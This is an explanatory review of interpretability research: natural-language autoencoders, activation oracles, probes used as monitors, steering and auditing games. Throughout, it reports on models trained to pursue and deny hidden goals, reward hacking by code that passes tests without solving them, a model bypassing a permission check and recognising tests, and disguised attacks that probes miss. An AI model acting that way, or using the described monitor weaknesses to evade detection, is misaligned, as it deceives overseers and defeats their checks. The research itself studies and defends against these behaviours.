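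The trained models' features were therefore different, but the average label score did not reflect the difference. This means that a high average score cannot show that SAEs learn something meaningful from trained models, though Heap and colleagues do not conclude that SAEs learn nothing meaningful from them.

### How natural-language autoencoders work

A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) describes a whole activation instead of labelling features one at a time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built theirs from two copies of the model under study.

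The verbaliser turns an activation h into text. The researchers prompt it for a description and replace the vector of a placeholder token in the prompt with a scaled copy of h. The verbaliser then writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor estimates h from z. It is a copy of the model cut off at the layer that h came from, and it receives z but not h or the original text. A fitted map converts its activation at the last token into the estimate, ĥ.

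Training has three parts:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes down what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The researchers train the verbaliser to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries.
2. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of each new activation. The reward for a description is −‖h − ĥ‖², or a logarithmic version of it, and reinforcement learning makes descriptions with higher rewards more likely. A penalty on changes to the verbaliser's behaviour helps to keep the text readable.
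3. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by reducing ‖h − ĥ‖². This happens alongside the second part, so both models improve together.

The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which is

1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation and E denotes an average over many activations. It is 0 for a reconstructor that always returns the average and 1 for a perfect one. The first part of training brought it to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

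### Why good reconstruction does not ensure true statements

A description affects the reward only through the activation that the reconstructor produces from it. If the verbaliser writes "the text mentions King Jungjong" for every passage about Korean history, the reconstructor can learn to associate that sentence with Korean history and rebuild the activation well, even when the passage mentions no king. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* notes more generally that the training objective does not require descriptions to be legible or accurate.

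In early experiments that skipped the summaries by Claude, some descriptions became garbled even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked whether their finished NLAs relied on a hidden code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered reconstruction only slightly, so the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words, though this doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are true.

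The researchers measured how often this happens by having Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out claims about the input text and check them. A substantial share of the NLAs' claims were false, and that share stayed roughly constant during training. Claims about general themes were more often right than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were at least related to the text. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for verifying individual claims.

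These results concern claims about the input text, which anyone can check by reading it. A claim such as "the model suspects a test" can't be checked that way, and it could be wrong more or less often than claims about the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise looking for repeated themes and confirming them by other methods.

### How the researchers checked their cases

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, descriptions of its activations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the model from answering in Russian. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated reply. This supports their account of where the behaviour came from, but it does not support every sentence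 in the descriptions.

In another case, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to an output, also indicated that the model relied more on its earlier answer than on the tool's.

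The researchers tested two other cases by intervention. In the first, Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and descriptions at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit". They rewrote a description to be about a mouse and passed both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two outputs, Δ, gave a steering direction:

h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house", but the steering succeeded only about half the time. Replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect. The edited text also contained the word "mouse", so the direction might simply have made that word more likely.

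The second intervention avoids that objection. The system prompt stated that even numbers earned a reward, while the user asked for an odd one, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions produced a direction that led to more odd answers than a random direction. This is better evidence that the descriptions captured something that affects the model's choice. However, the model's original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

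NLAs also helped in an audit of a model that Anthropic had trained to pursue a hidden aim. Anthropic reports that an auditing agent with an NLA but no access to the training data found the aim in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for agents without an NLA.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers a question about an activation instead of writing a general description. Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs on three kinds of data. The first is questions about the instructions in a system prompt, such as what tone the assistant should use. The second is yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true. In the third, which needs no human labels, the oracle receives activations from a stretch of text and predicts up to 20 tokens before or after it.

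After the oracle's second layer, the researchers take its own activation h at the placeholder in the prompt and add the activation v, scaled to the same length:

h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖

The oracle then answers as a chatbot would. Its training does not teach it to express uncertainty, so it often gives an answer even when it has little evidence for one.

A question put to an oracle can suggest its own answer. Someone who asks whether a model represents the user as Russian may get a plausible "yes" that depends little on the activation. An NLA receives no such hint, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to a theme that appears in its output unprompted. They also trained their own oracles and found that simple changes in wording shifted the oracles' scores by about 10%.

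### Whether the answer comes from the activation

A verbaliser is a language model with its own knowledge. If an activation reveals that the text was about the United States, the verbaliser can answer "dollar" to a question about currency without learning what the other model knows. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested for this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026, first released in 2025). They define privileged information as information available from a model's internal states but not from prompting it.

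Patchscopes and latent interpretation tuning (LIT) came before activation oracles and NLAs. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a copy of the model without further training, while LIT trains the copy to answer questions about activations. The baseline was the same model, given the original text and the question but no activations. On factual questions from earlier studies, the Llama-3.1-8B baseline answered 64% correctly, compared with 64% for LIT and 38% for Patchscopes. On Ministral-8B, the baseline scored 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%. Correct answers to those questions therefore could not show that a method had extracted any information beyond what was in the text.

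A stricter test needs facts that only the model under study has learned. Li and colleagues invented people with a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and fine-tuned a model on their biographies. They then gave verbalisers the model's activations from text about these people. LIT identified 72% of the countries when the attributes suited the names, but 3% when the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people. After the shuffle, the verbalisers' answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones. Both methods scored zero when the names and attributes were invented words.

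They also did the reverse, teaching invented facts to the verbaliser but not to the model under study. LIT then gave the "right" answer for 12% to 45% of people, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes for 24% to 50%. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some of these answers may have been lucky guesses. But even a lucky guess had to draw on the verbaliser's knowledge, because the model under study had never encountered the invented values.

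The verbalisers may have failed because the activations contained little that was easy to read. In a related experiment with invented people, linear probes on the activations averaged only about 25%.

Karvonen and colleagues later ran a version of the shuffled test with activation oracles that had never seen the biographies. On the open-weight models, accuracy rose from about 5% with an untrained verbaliser to about 14% with full training, and it reached 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. The fine-tuned models answered over 80% of such questions when asked directly. The oracles therefore recovered some knowledge that was in neither the text nor their own weights, but missed most of it.

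The same problem affects how we should interpret the NLA audit. The researchers built the verbaliser from the misaligned model itself, so its weights already contained knowledge of the hidden aim. A statement about the aim could therefore have come from those weights rather than from the activation. An auditor who only wants to discover the aim can ignore this difference, but it matters to anyone claiming that the model was representing the aim at that moment.

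### Counterfactual simulatability

If nobody knows the true cause of a behaviour, nobody can compare an explanation with it directly. Counterfactual simulatability offers an indirect test, which is whether the explanation helps someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. It can be measured as

gain = score with the explanation − score without it

where both scores come from the same predictor on the same edited inputs. If a model makes an error because a variable has a misleading name, for example, renaming the variable should remove the error.

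Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, used this idea to test SAEs, NLAs and activation oracles on behaviours that arose without special training. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), finds such behaviours and runs experiments on them:

1. The model under study gives 30 responses to each prompt. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
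2. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses. It also writes a fixed yes-or-no question for detecting that behaviour.
3. An investigating agent edits the prompt to test possible causes, usually 10 to 15 times. Each edit gets 30 new responses, and another model applies the fixed question to every response.
4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and only investigations with high scores go into the test.

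In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters a and b. With the names "upper" and "lower", it was wrong about 57% of the time. Removing the rest of the program made little difference, which is evidence that the surrounding code did not cause the error.

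Karvonen and colleagues used the measured results of the edits as the answer key, rather than the agent's explanations, because many of the explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each test item is a claim that a certain edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out everything in between. This gap reduces the effect of chance. When a behaviour occurs about half the time, the difference between two sets of 30 responses has a standard error of about 13 points, so a 15-point change could easily be noise, but a 50-point change almost certainly is not.

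They then removed claims that had vague causes, relied on edits that changed several things at once, or had results that did not reproduce. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B.

### Three tools and no uplift

In the main test, Claude Opus 4.8 read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true, either with no tools or with up to five uses of one of three tools. With these tools, it could question an activation oracle, request NLA descriptions at up to 32 tokens per use, or see the 15 most active SAE features, with their automatic labels, at each of up to 32 tokens. The researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors. The table gives AUROCs for the claims about Gemma.

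| What the predictor had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two clearly lowered Gemini's. The tools did not help on Qwen3-8B either. Changing the number of tool uses or tokens made no reliable difference, and Claude Fable 5 found no gain in an overnight search for better prompts and settings.

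A possible reason is that the NLA outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit changed and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. An explicit statement that one caused the other appeared for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Searching the descriptions at every token, not just those the predictor had chosen, raised this to 1.2%. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they mostly repeated what the conversation already showed. Adding them to the prediction from the conversation raised the AUROC by only 0.001.

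The predictor used the tools. The NLA changed Opus's yes-or-no answer on 16% of true claims and 10% of false ones, mostly towards "no effect". Accuracy therefore rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

In an earlier run, the predictor was wrong about one such change. Gemma had called a tool with "xqc" as the name of a streaming channel, although the user had not named one. It had copied the default value from another tool's description, and changing that default stopped the behaviour. The NLA descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor concluded that the default did not matter. The descriptions may have accurately described Gemma's associations with the name, but those associations did not cause Gemma to use it.

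### How far the null result reaches

The result is strong evidence against relying on these three tools, in their current form, to find which part of a prompt caused an ordinary behaviour. The comparison is demanding because the predictor is a capable model that can read the whole conversation. Even so, two Qwen models trained on the results of earlier experiments beat Opus 4.8 at predicting their own behaviour, by 0.015 and 0.033 AUROC on the full set of claims, before the researchers removed any. That advantage probably did not come from special access to their own activations, because in a separate test a different model trained on the same data predicted just as well.

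The researchers allowed the tools only to read activations, because a predictor that could edit the prompt could get the answer by running the edit. They also excluded steering and patching, which can come close to doing the same. The test therefore gives no information about interventions. It also cannot show whether the activations lack the causal information or current tools fail to extract it. Some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit, so the highest achievable score is unknown.

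Most of the behaviours were also simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story. Karvonen and colleagues suggest in their summary that more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may be represented more clearly in the activations. They still consider failure on simple, checkable cases a bad sign for harder ones. The same kinds of tools have helped in auditing games, where fine-tuning often leaves traces of a concept that is not in the prompt. In CHIVE's cases, the cause is usually in the prompt, and the predictor needs information about how that cause is connected to the behaviour.

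An NLA was probably not needed to think of the hypotheses in four cases from the NLA paper, including the Russian replies and the rigged calculation. This weakens a reply that defenders of NLAs could make, that their main use is to suggest hypotheses, not to choose between them. Karvonen and colleagues described each behaviour without its cause and asked two older Claude models for five possible causes. For every behaviour, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have made guessing easier, but probably not by enough to change the conclusion.

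In practice, people often use NLA descriptions to judge what a model believed, such as whether it knew that its clean-up code was hiding misbehaviour. Such a claim could be true even if it doesn't help predict the effect of an edit, so CHIVE does not refute it. There is also some evidence that NLAs can track such states. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted how often descriptions indicated that Opus 4.6 recognised a test. The count rose when they steered the model towards that recognition and fell when they steered it away. More realistic prompts also tended to lower it. They use the count to compare conditions, not to measure how strongly the model believes something.

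Claims about what a model believes often imply that the belief caused its behaviour. Learning that a model considered it legitimate to bypass a permission check is reassuring only if the model would have respected the check had it considered the bypass illegitimate. Karvonen and colleagues advise treating such inferences as suggestive until an intervention supports them. They also note that most of Anthropic's published case studies do not report what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone, which makes it hard to tell how much the tool added.

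## How is practical usefulness measured, and what has been found?

A test of practical usefulness starts from a task that somebody wants done, such as spotting misuse or finding a model's hidden faults. The same person or system does the task with the tool and without it, and the difference is the uplift:

uplift = performance with the tool − performance without it

A tool's practical usefulness should be measured against the best alternative, because even if the tool helps, something else might have helped more. Both should get the same amount of tuning, and their scores should be reported with the resources each requires. For an interpretability tool, these include access to activations, which customers of a commercial model usually lack, as well as computing, labelled data and the time people spend on false alarms. By this standard, probes have done well as monitors that need little computing.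 Steering and SAEs have mostly done worse than simpler methods, although some recent steering results are better, and tools for auditing models have a mixed record.

### Monitoring for rare events

Suppose a developer monitors a million interactions, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest. It therefore catches 90 harmful interactions and wrongly flags 9,999 harmless ones, so only 0.9% of its 10,089 alarms are real. If b is the share of interactions that are harmful, r the share of those that the monitor catches and f its false-alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are real is

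precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Catching all 100 harmful interactions would raise the precision only to 1.0%. For half the alarms to be correct, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to 0.009%, or about one in 11,000. A high AUROC does not guarantee that a detector can achieve this, because it summarises performance over all possible false-alarm rates, most of which would be too high in practice.

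The error rates in this example are realistic. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues report a probe that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated chats. They still considered the probe insufficient as a robust defence.

Such a monitor can be useful as a first filter. Suppose a language model checks every conversation the probe flags, and it also catches 90% of harmful cases and flags 1% of harmless ones. If the two monitors make independent errors, 81 real alarms and about 100 false ones remain, so 45% of the alarms that reach a person are real. The language model processes about 10,000 conversations instead of a million, and the probe adds little computation because the monitored model has already computed the activations. But the two monitors together miss 19 harmful interactions,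 while the language model alone would miss 10. Independence is an optimistic assumption, since a harmless question about computer security might trigger both monitors.

### The probes in Gemini

Google DeepMind has deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyber-attacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Long prompts were the main difficulty. A simple linear probe averages its score over all tokens, so a 100-token attack in a 100,000-token prompt gets only a thousandth of the weight. The probe the researchers selected for further tests takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and reports the highest one. It handled long prompts well even though its training data contained none.

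The table compares probes with Gemini models that read the prompt and classify it. The last column is the error over nine test sets, with a false alarm on ordinary traffic weighted ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

| Monitor | False alarms on ordinary coding prompts | Attacks missed in long prompts | Disguised attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.04% |
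| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 55.4% | 41.8% | 3.71% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Linear probe, averaged | 1.1% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.18% |

The selected probe came fairly close to Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. It was much worse at catching attacks that another model had disguised as stories.

Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with Flash. The probe classifies clear positives and negatives, and only the uncertain cases go to Flash. This system had a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The lower error may be luck, because the error bars mostly overlap and the researchers found the best settings using the test results, but the saving is too large to be luck.

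### What probes add to reading the text

A probe that only matches a text monitor can still save money, but it would be more valuable if it also caught things the text does not reveal. Early comparisons gave little evidence that probes do this. Apollo Research found that its best deception probes performed about as well as GPT-4o reading the transcript, and acknowledged that it had put more work into the probes than into the GPT-4o baseline.

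Later results favour probes more clearly. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, cite a 2025 study by Parrack and colleagues as evidence that probes equal or beat text monitors on many tasks. They trained their own probes on 163,016 transcripts, labelled for whether the model had said something it had reason to believe was false. Natarajan and colleagues had found that one simple probe gains little across different kinds of deception. Hollinsworth and colleagues used more varied data and larger probes, and performance was still improving at the full training set size.

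They tested the probes on agents with secret instructions to do something the user had not asked for. After each step, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's score for the answer "Yes" with its score for "No". On two benchmarks, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest text monitors. The gap was much larger at a false-alarm rate of 1%. With Qwen3.5-397B as the agent, one probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after the secret task began than a monitor built on the language model Kimi K3 did.

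This comparison has several weaknesses. The text monitors could not read the agent's reasoning, and the strongest commercial models did poorly as monitors because their providers blocked many of the requests. The researchers also chose the cut-offs using the test data. And a false-alarm rate of 1% per step means an honest run of 100 steps triggers one false alarm on average.

The strongest case for reading activations concerns lies that no text monitor could detect. Two models may deny having a hidden goal in the same words when only one of them has it. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on eight models that they or other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The probes' AUROC was above 0.90 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for the last. But a simpler method that did not require a probe did equally well. The researchers asked the model whether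 it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. The median AUROC was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probe.

One of the eight models had a hidden goal only when the system prompt identified the user as a business customer. With business customers, the probe detected 94% of the model's false denials at a false-alarm rate of 2%. With other users, it flagged only 2% of the model's denials of the same goal. Those denials may be sincere if the model behaves normally with those users, but a developer who tested the model only with them would not learn about the goal.

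Precision is less of a problem when the behaviour is common, as reward hacking can be. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the intended task. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports it in 50% to 96% of runs across three open-weight models and three benchmarks. If half of all runs are hacks, 99% of alarms are correct for a monitor with the error rates from the example above. A developer could use such a monitor to pause a training run or to find badly designed tasks.

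Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, also reports that its probes catch cases missed by language models that read the agent's reasoning. This suggests that the two methods could complement each other, but it doesn't show that probes catch more cases overall at the same false-alarm rate. The high rates of reward hacking also depend on a broad definition, which includes copying a remembered solution when the instructions say to solve the problem.

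### Steering compared with prompting

People can usually change a model's behavior by prompting it. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering with prompting and with fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights. They sampled 500 concepts from SAE feature labels for each of four layers in two Gemma-2 models. The task was to work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to unrelated instructions.

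A language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 separately for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which penalises steering so strong that it ruins the text. The researchers chose the strength for each concept on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half. For the prompting baseline, another language model wrote a prompt for each concept.

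They also tested how well most of the methods could detect the concepts. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both jobs) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
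| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

The linear probe was among the best detectors but was worse at steering than the SAE features, another case where a direction was useful for detecting a concept but not for controlling it well. The good detection scores are less impressive because counting words worked almost as well. A language model had written the positive examples to contain the concept, which left statistical cues in the wording.

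Prompting may have an unfair advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions. That would matter in a test of whether a direction represents a concept, but not to someone who wants the model to mention a bridge. A better objection is to AxBench's choice of concepts. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises the benchmark because concepts taken from SAE features are often fine-grained, and because its instructions were not designed to test particular concepts. Methods that do badly on AxBench might do better on broad traits.

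Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, compared steering with prompting on Gemma-2-9B. Their steering method starts from the difference between a concept's average activation and the average for all concepts, then removes the parts along which the other concepts vary more than the target. Prompting scored higher on AxBench (1.03 against 0.84), but steering scored higher on truthfulness (92.2 against 71.9 out of 100), emotion (89.4 against 76.7) and personality (82.4 against 70.4). However, the prompts were short instructions, while the researchers tuned the steering separately for each concept. The truthfulness prompt was a particularly weak baseline, since the model scored higher (79.5) with no prompt or steering.

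Another approach is to imitate what a prompt does to the activations. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, ran models on the same text with and without a steering prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering pushes equally hard everywhere. They therefore trained an edit whose strength depends on the activation:

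h + α × max(0, w·h + b) × z

Here z is the steering direction, and w and b determine how strongly to steer at each token. With one such edit at every layer, the method beat prompting on the two AxBench subsets tested, scoring 0.871 to 0.731 on the smaller model and 1.120 to 1.075 on the larger one. On the smaller model, the answers became noticeably less relevant to the instruction.

The results were mixed on instructions about format and language. For format instructions, Gemma-2-9B followed 85.7% with prompting alone, compared with 71.9% with the best steering method. Adding steering to the prompt raised the rate to 93.1%. The combination also beat prompting alone on the other three models, although the text often became less coherent. This suggests that steering may be more useful as a supplement to prompts than as a replacement. The training method needs examples of successful prompting,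 so it cannot help when no prompt can produce the behaviour.

Steering may have a clearer advantage over prompting when users try to override the developer's instructions. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) presents *RePS*, a steering method that narrowed the gap with prompting on larger tests. When used to suppress a concept, RePS also kept working under attacks that made instructions in the prompt fail.

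### SAEs compared with simple methods

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs lead to better probes. They collected 113 classification datasets, with tasks such as predicting whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each dataset, they fitted a logistic regression to the SAE features, usually 16 or 128, whose average activity differed most between the two classes. They expected this to help most when labels were few or unreliable, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features has less opportunity to fit noise.

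Their main test simulates choosing from a set of methods. For each dataset, the researchers took five standard methods, including logistic regression on the raw activations, picked the one with the best AUROC on validation data, and recorded its AUROC on separate test data. They then added SAE probes to the set and repeated the procedure. This measures what SAEs add to existing methods, and choosing on validation data avoids crediting SAEs for lucky wins on the test data.

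With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes gave no meaningful average gain with as few as two training examples or with very uneven classes. In direct comparisons, they did not beat logistic regression when up to half of the labels were wrong. They often did worse than it when the test data differed from the training data, for example in language.

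SAEs also seemed useful for finding faulty labels and accidental cues in the data, because people can read descriptions of the features, but Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results with simple baselines. They mention three earlier successes, in which researchers used SAE features to remove a bias from a classifier, to find misaligned features in a model of human preferences, and to stop a model from writing regular expressions when they had few labelled examples. Each study examined a single case, and the baselines varied in rigour.

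Bad labels may explain some of the poor steering results. Wu and colleagues blamed part of the SAEs' low AxBench score on automatic descriptions, which often name single words. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced these descriptions with the topic tags that people attach to posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They matched each tag to features that were active on posts with that tag and inactive on others. After dropping features that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, they kept the 50 best matches for each forum.

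Steering with these features came close to LoRA's AxBench score on several forums, although prompting was still better. The test was easier than the original because it covered only topics for which the SAE had a well-matched feature, and prompting also improved with the new labels. LoRA's score was also modest. On one layer of the same model, it scored 0.60, compared with 1.08 for prompting. The method also needs labelled posts, whereas one of the main attractions of SAEs is that they can be trained without labels.

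### Auditing games

In all of these tasks, someone has already named the concept. SAEs and verbalisers might do better when nobody knows what to look for, as in an audit. Researchers study audits with auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and another tries to discover it. In a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, three of four teams discovered the model's hidden reward-hacking objective. Games with human teams are a poor way to compare many tools, because people who have learned the answer cannot play the same game again.

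In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the teams with an AI agent. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations. They implanted each behaviour in two ways (with example conversations or with documents describing it) and combined each of these with two ways of training the model not to confess. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one additional tool or set of tools. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any matched the hidden behaviour. They ran the agent 16 times on every model and tool combination.

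With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools did not use activations. One used another language model to write many text openings, which the audited model then continued outside the chat format. This tool raised the success rate to 58.0%. Steering the audited model towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%.

The five tools that used activations worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On these models, the tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%, while the best alternative, the text-continuation tool, reached 86.6%. On models with the stronger training against confession, the activation tools reduced success by 3 to 4 points.

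SAEs did help with one model, which had learned to express scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, which showed features related to AI governance. However, activation oracles led to success in 14 of 16 runs, and two tools that needed no activations did so in 15. The SAEs and oracles read activations from 50 general prompts, which may have made them less useful for finding behaviours that appear only in particular situations.

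### When the evidence doesn't reach the answer

A tool can reveal the right evidence without helping the agent that uses it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and their runs suggest several causes.

Agents often failed to use the tools they were given. In two-thirds of the runs that offered a basic text-continuation tool, the agent never called it. A version of the tool that wrote the openings for the agent and returned many results at once was more successful.

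The agent also spent time on false leads, because models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have. In other runs, it saw relevant evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. The agent saw SAE features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but it asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for this kind of cheating.

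The gap also affected tools that don't read activations. Summaries of conversations with another model directly described that model's growing enthusiasm, but the agent mistook it for flattery. Better agents may therefore get more out of the same evidence, and newer versions of Haiku have appeared since this test. Scoring only the tool's output would not reveal this problem, which is a reason to test tools with the people or agents who will use them.

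### How the training of test models affects results

Researchers who implant a behaviour in a model can unintentionally make it easier or harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, argue that these test models should have the target behaviour, keep the unmodified model's abilities, and produce natural text and activations. They retrained 80 small models whose hidden rules determined yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. The models had first been trained on example answers, and scored only 86% as well as the unmodified model on a test of chat quality. Retraining them on pairs of better and worse answers restored much of the lost quality.

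The researchers then compared nine interpretability tools on the two versions. The logit lens, which converts activations from the middle layers directly into words, improved most on the models that had regained the most ability. In a second set of 19 models, its success also tended to be higher on models that scored better on a general knowledge test (rank correlation 0.76). A tool may therefore fail partly because the training has damaged the test model.

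Training can also make a behaviour too easy to find. Some models that had learned from documents showed traces of the training topic in their activations even on unrelated text. One remedy is to mix the trained weights with the original ones:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

Lowering q, which lies between 0 and 1, keeps the model closer to the original but weakens the implanted behaviour. This mixing better preserved the abilities and natural output of new models with biases about patients' sex, age or race.

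### From implanted to natural behaviours

A tool that helps find implanted behaviours may not help as much with behaviours that arise during ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's activations. Natural behaviours may be more spread out. This may partly explain why natural-language autoencoders helped in an audit of a model with a hidden aim but not in CHIVE, which tested behaviours that arose without special training.

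The games also differ from real audits because every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the agent can assume there is something to find and isn't penalised for making nine wrong guesses. A developer auditing a new model doesn't know whether it has a serious hidden fault. If few models do, false reports of faults could outnumber real discoveries, as false alarms do in monitoring. A more realistic game would include models with no planted behaviour and count the faults wrongly reported in them.

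Test models could also be harder to interpret than models with accidental faults. Some AuditBench models had extensive training to hide their behaviour, unlike a model with an accidental bias, and damage from fine-tuning can make a test model harder to interpret. Nobody knows which kind of test model most resembles a future model with a serious fault. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore recommend testing each tool on models trained in many different ways.

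## Must a useful tool find the cause, or is a reliable correlate enough?

Interpretability researchers disagree about whether a tool has to identify what produces a model's behaviour or whether a reliable correlate is good enough. A barometer, for example, predicts storms without causing them. That is enough for a sailor deciding whether to leave harbour, but nobody can prevent a storm by moving the needle. The reading also falls when someone carries the barometer up a mountain, even in fine weather.

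### The pragmatic position

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and argued for judging tools by their results.

1. The real goal is for much more capable future models to be safe, and nobody can test a tool on those models yet.
2. Without feedback, researchers easily fool themselves about their progress. The team spent much of 2024 improving how well SAEs rebuild activations, but could not say how low the error had to be or what a lower error would make possible.
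3. Researchers should therefore choose an intermediate goal, such as stopping models from acting differently when tested, and a proxy task that measures progress towards it today. Success on the task should make them more confident of reaching the goal.
4. They should try the simplest methods first. A method that works counts as progress even if nobody fully understands why it works.

Proxy tasks changed a Google DeepMind team's view of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The team had expected probes built on a few interpretable features to hold up better on new kinds of data, but they mostly did not. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Nanda (2025), rates SAEs highly for suggesting unexpected hypotheses. However, SAEs work less well than linear probes and steering vectors when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

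The pragmatic position allows causal claims. A proxy task can be a causal prediction, for example that ablating the refusal direction will make a model comply, or that a small change to a prompt will stop a deceptive act. The team asks only that a claim of understanding lead to a prediction that could fail, and it warns that a proxy can mislead. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", would do very well on a benchmark full of them but miss strategic deception.

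### The causal reply

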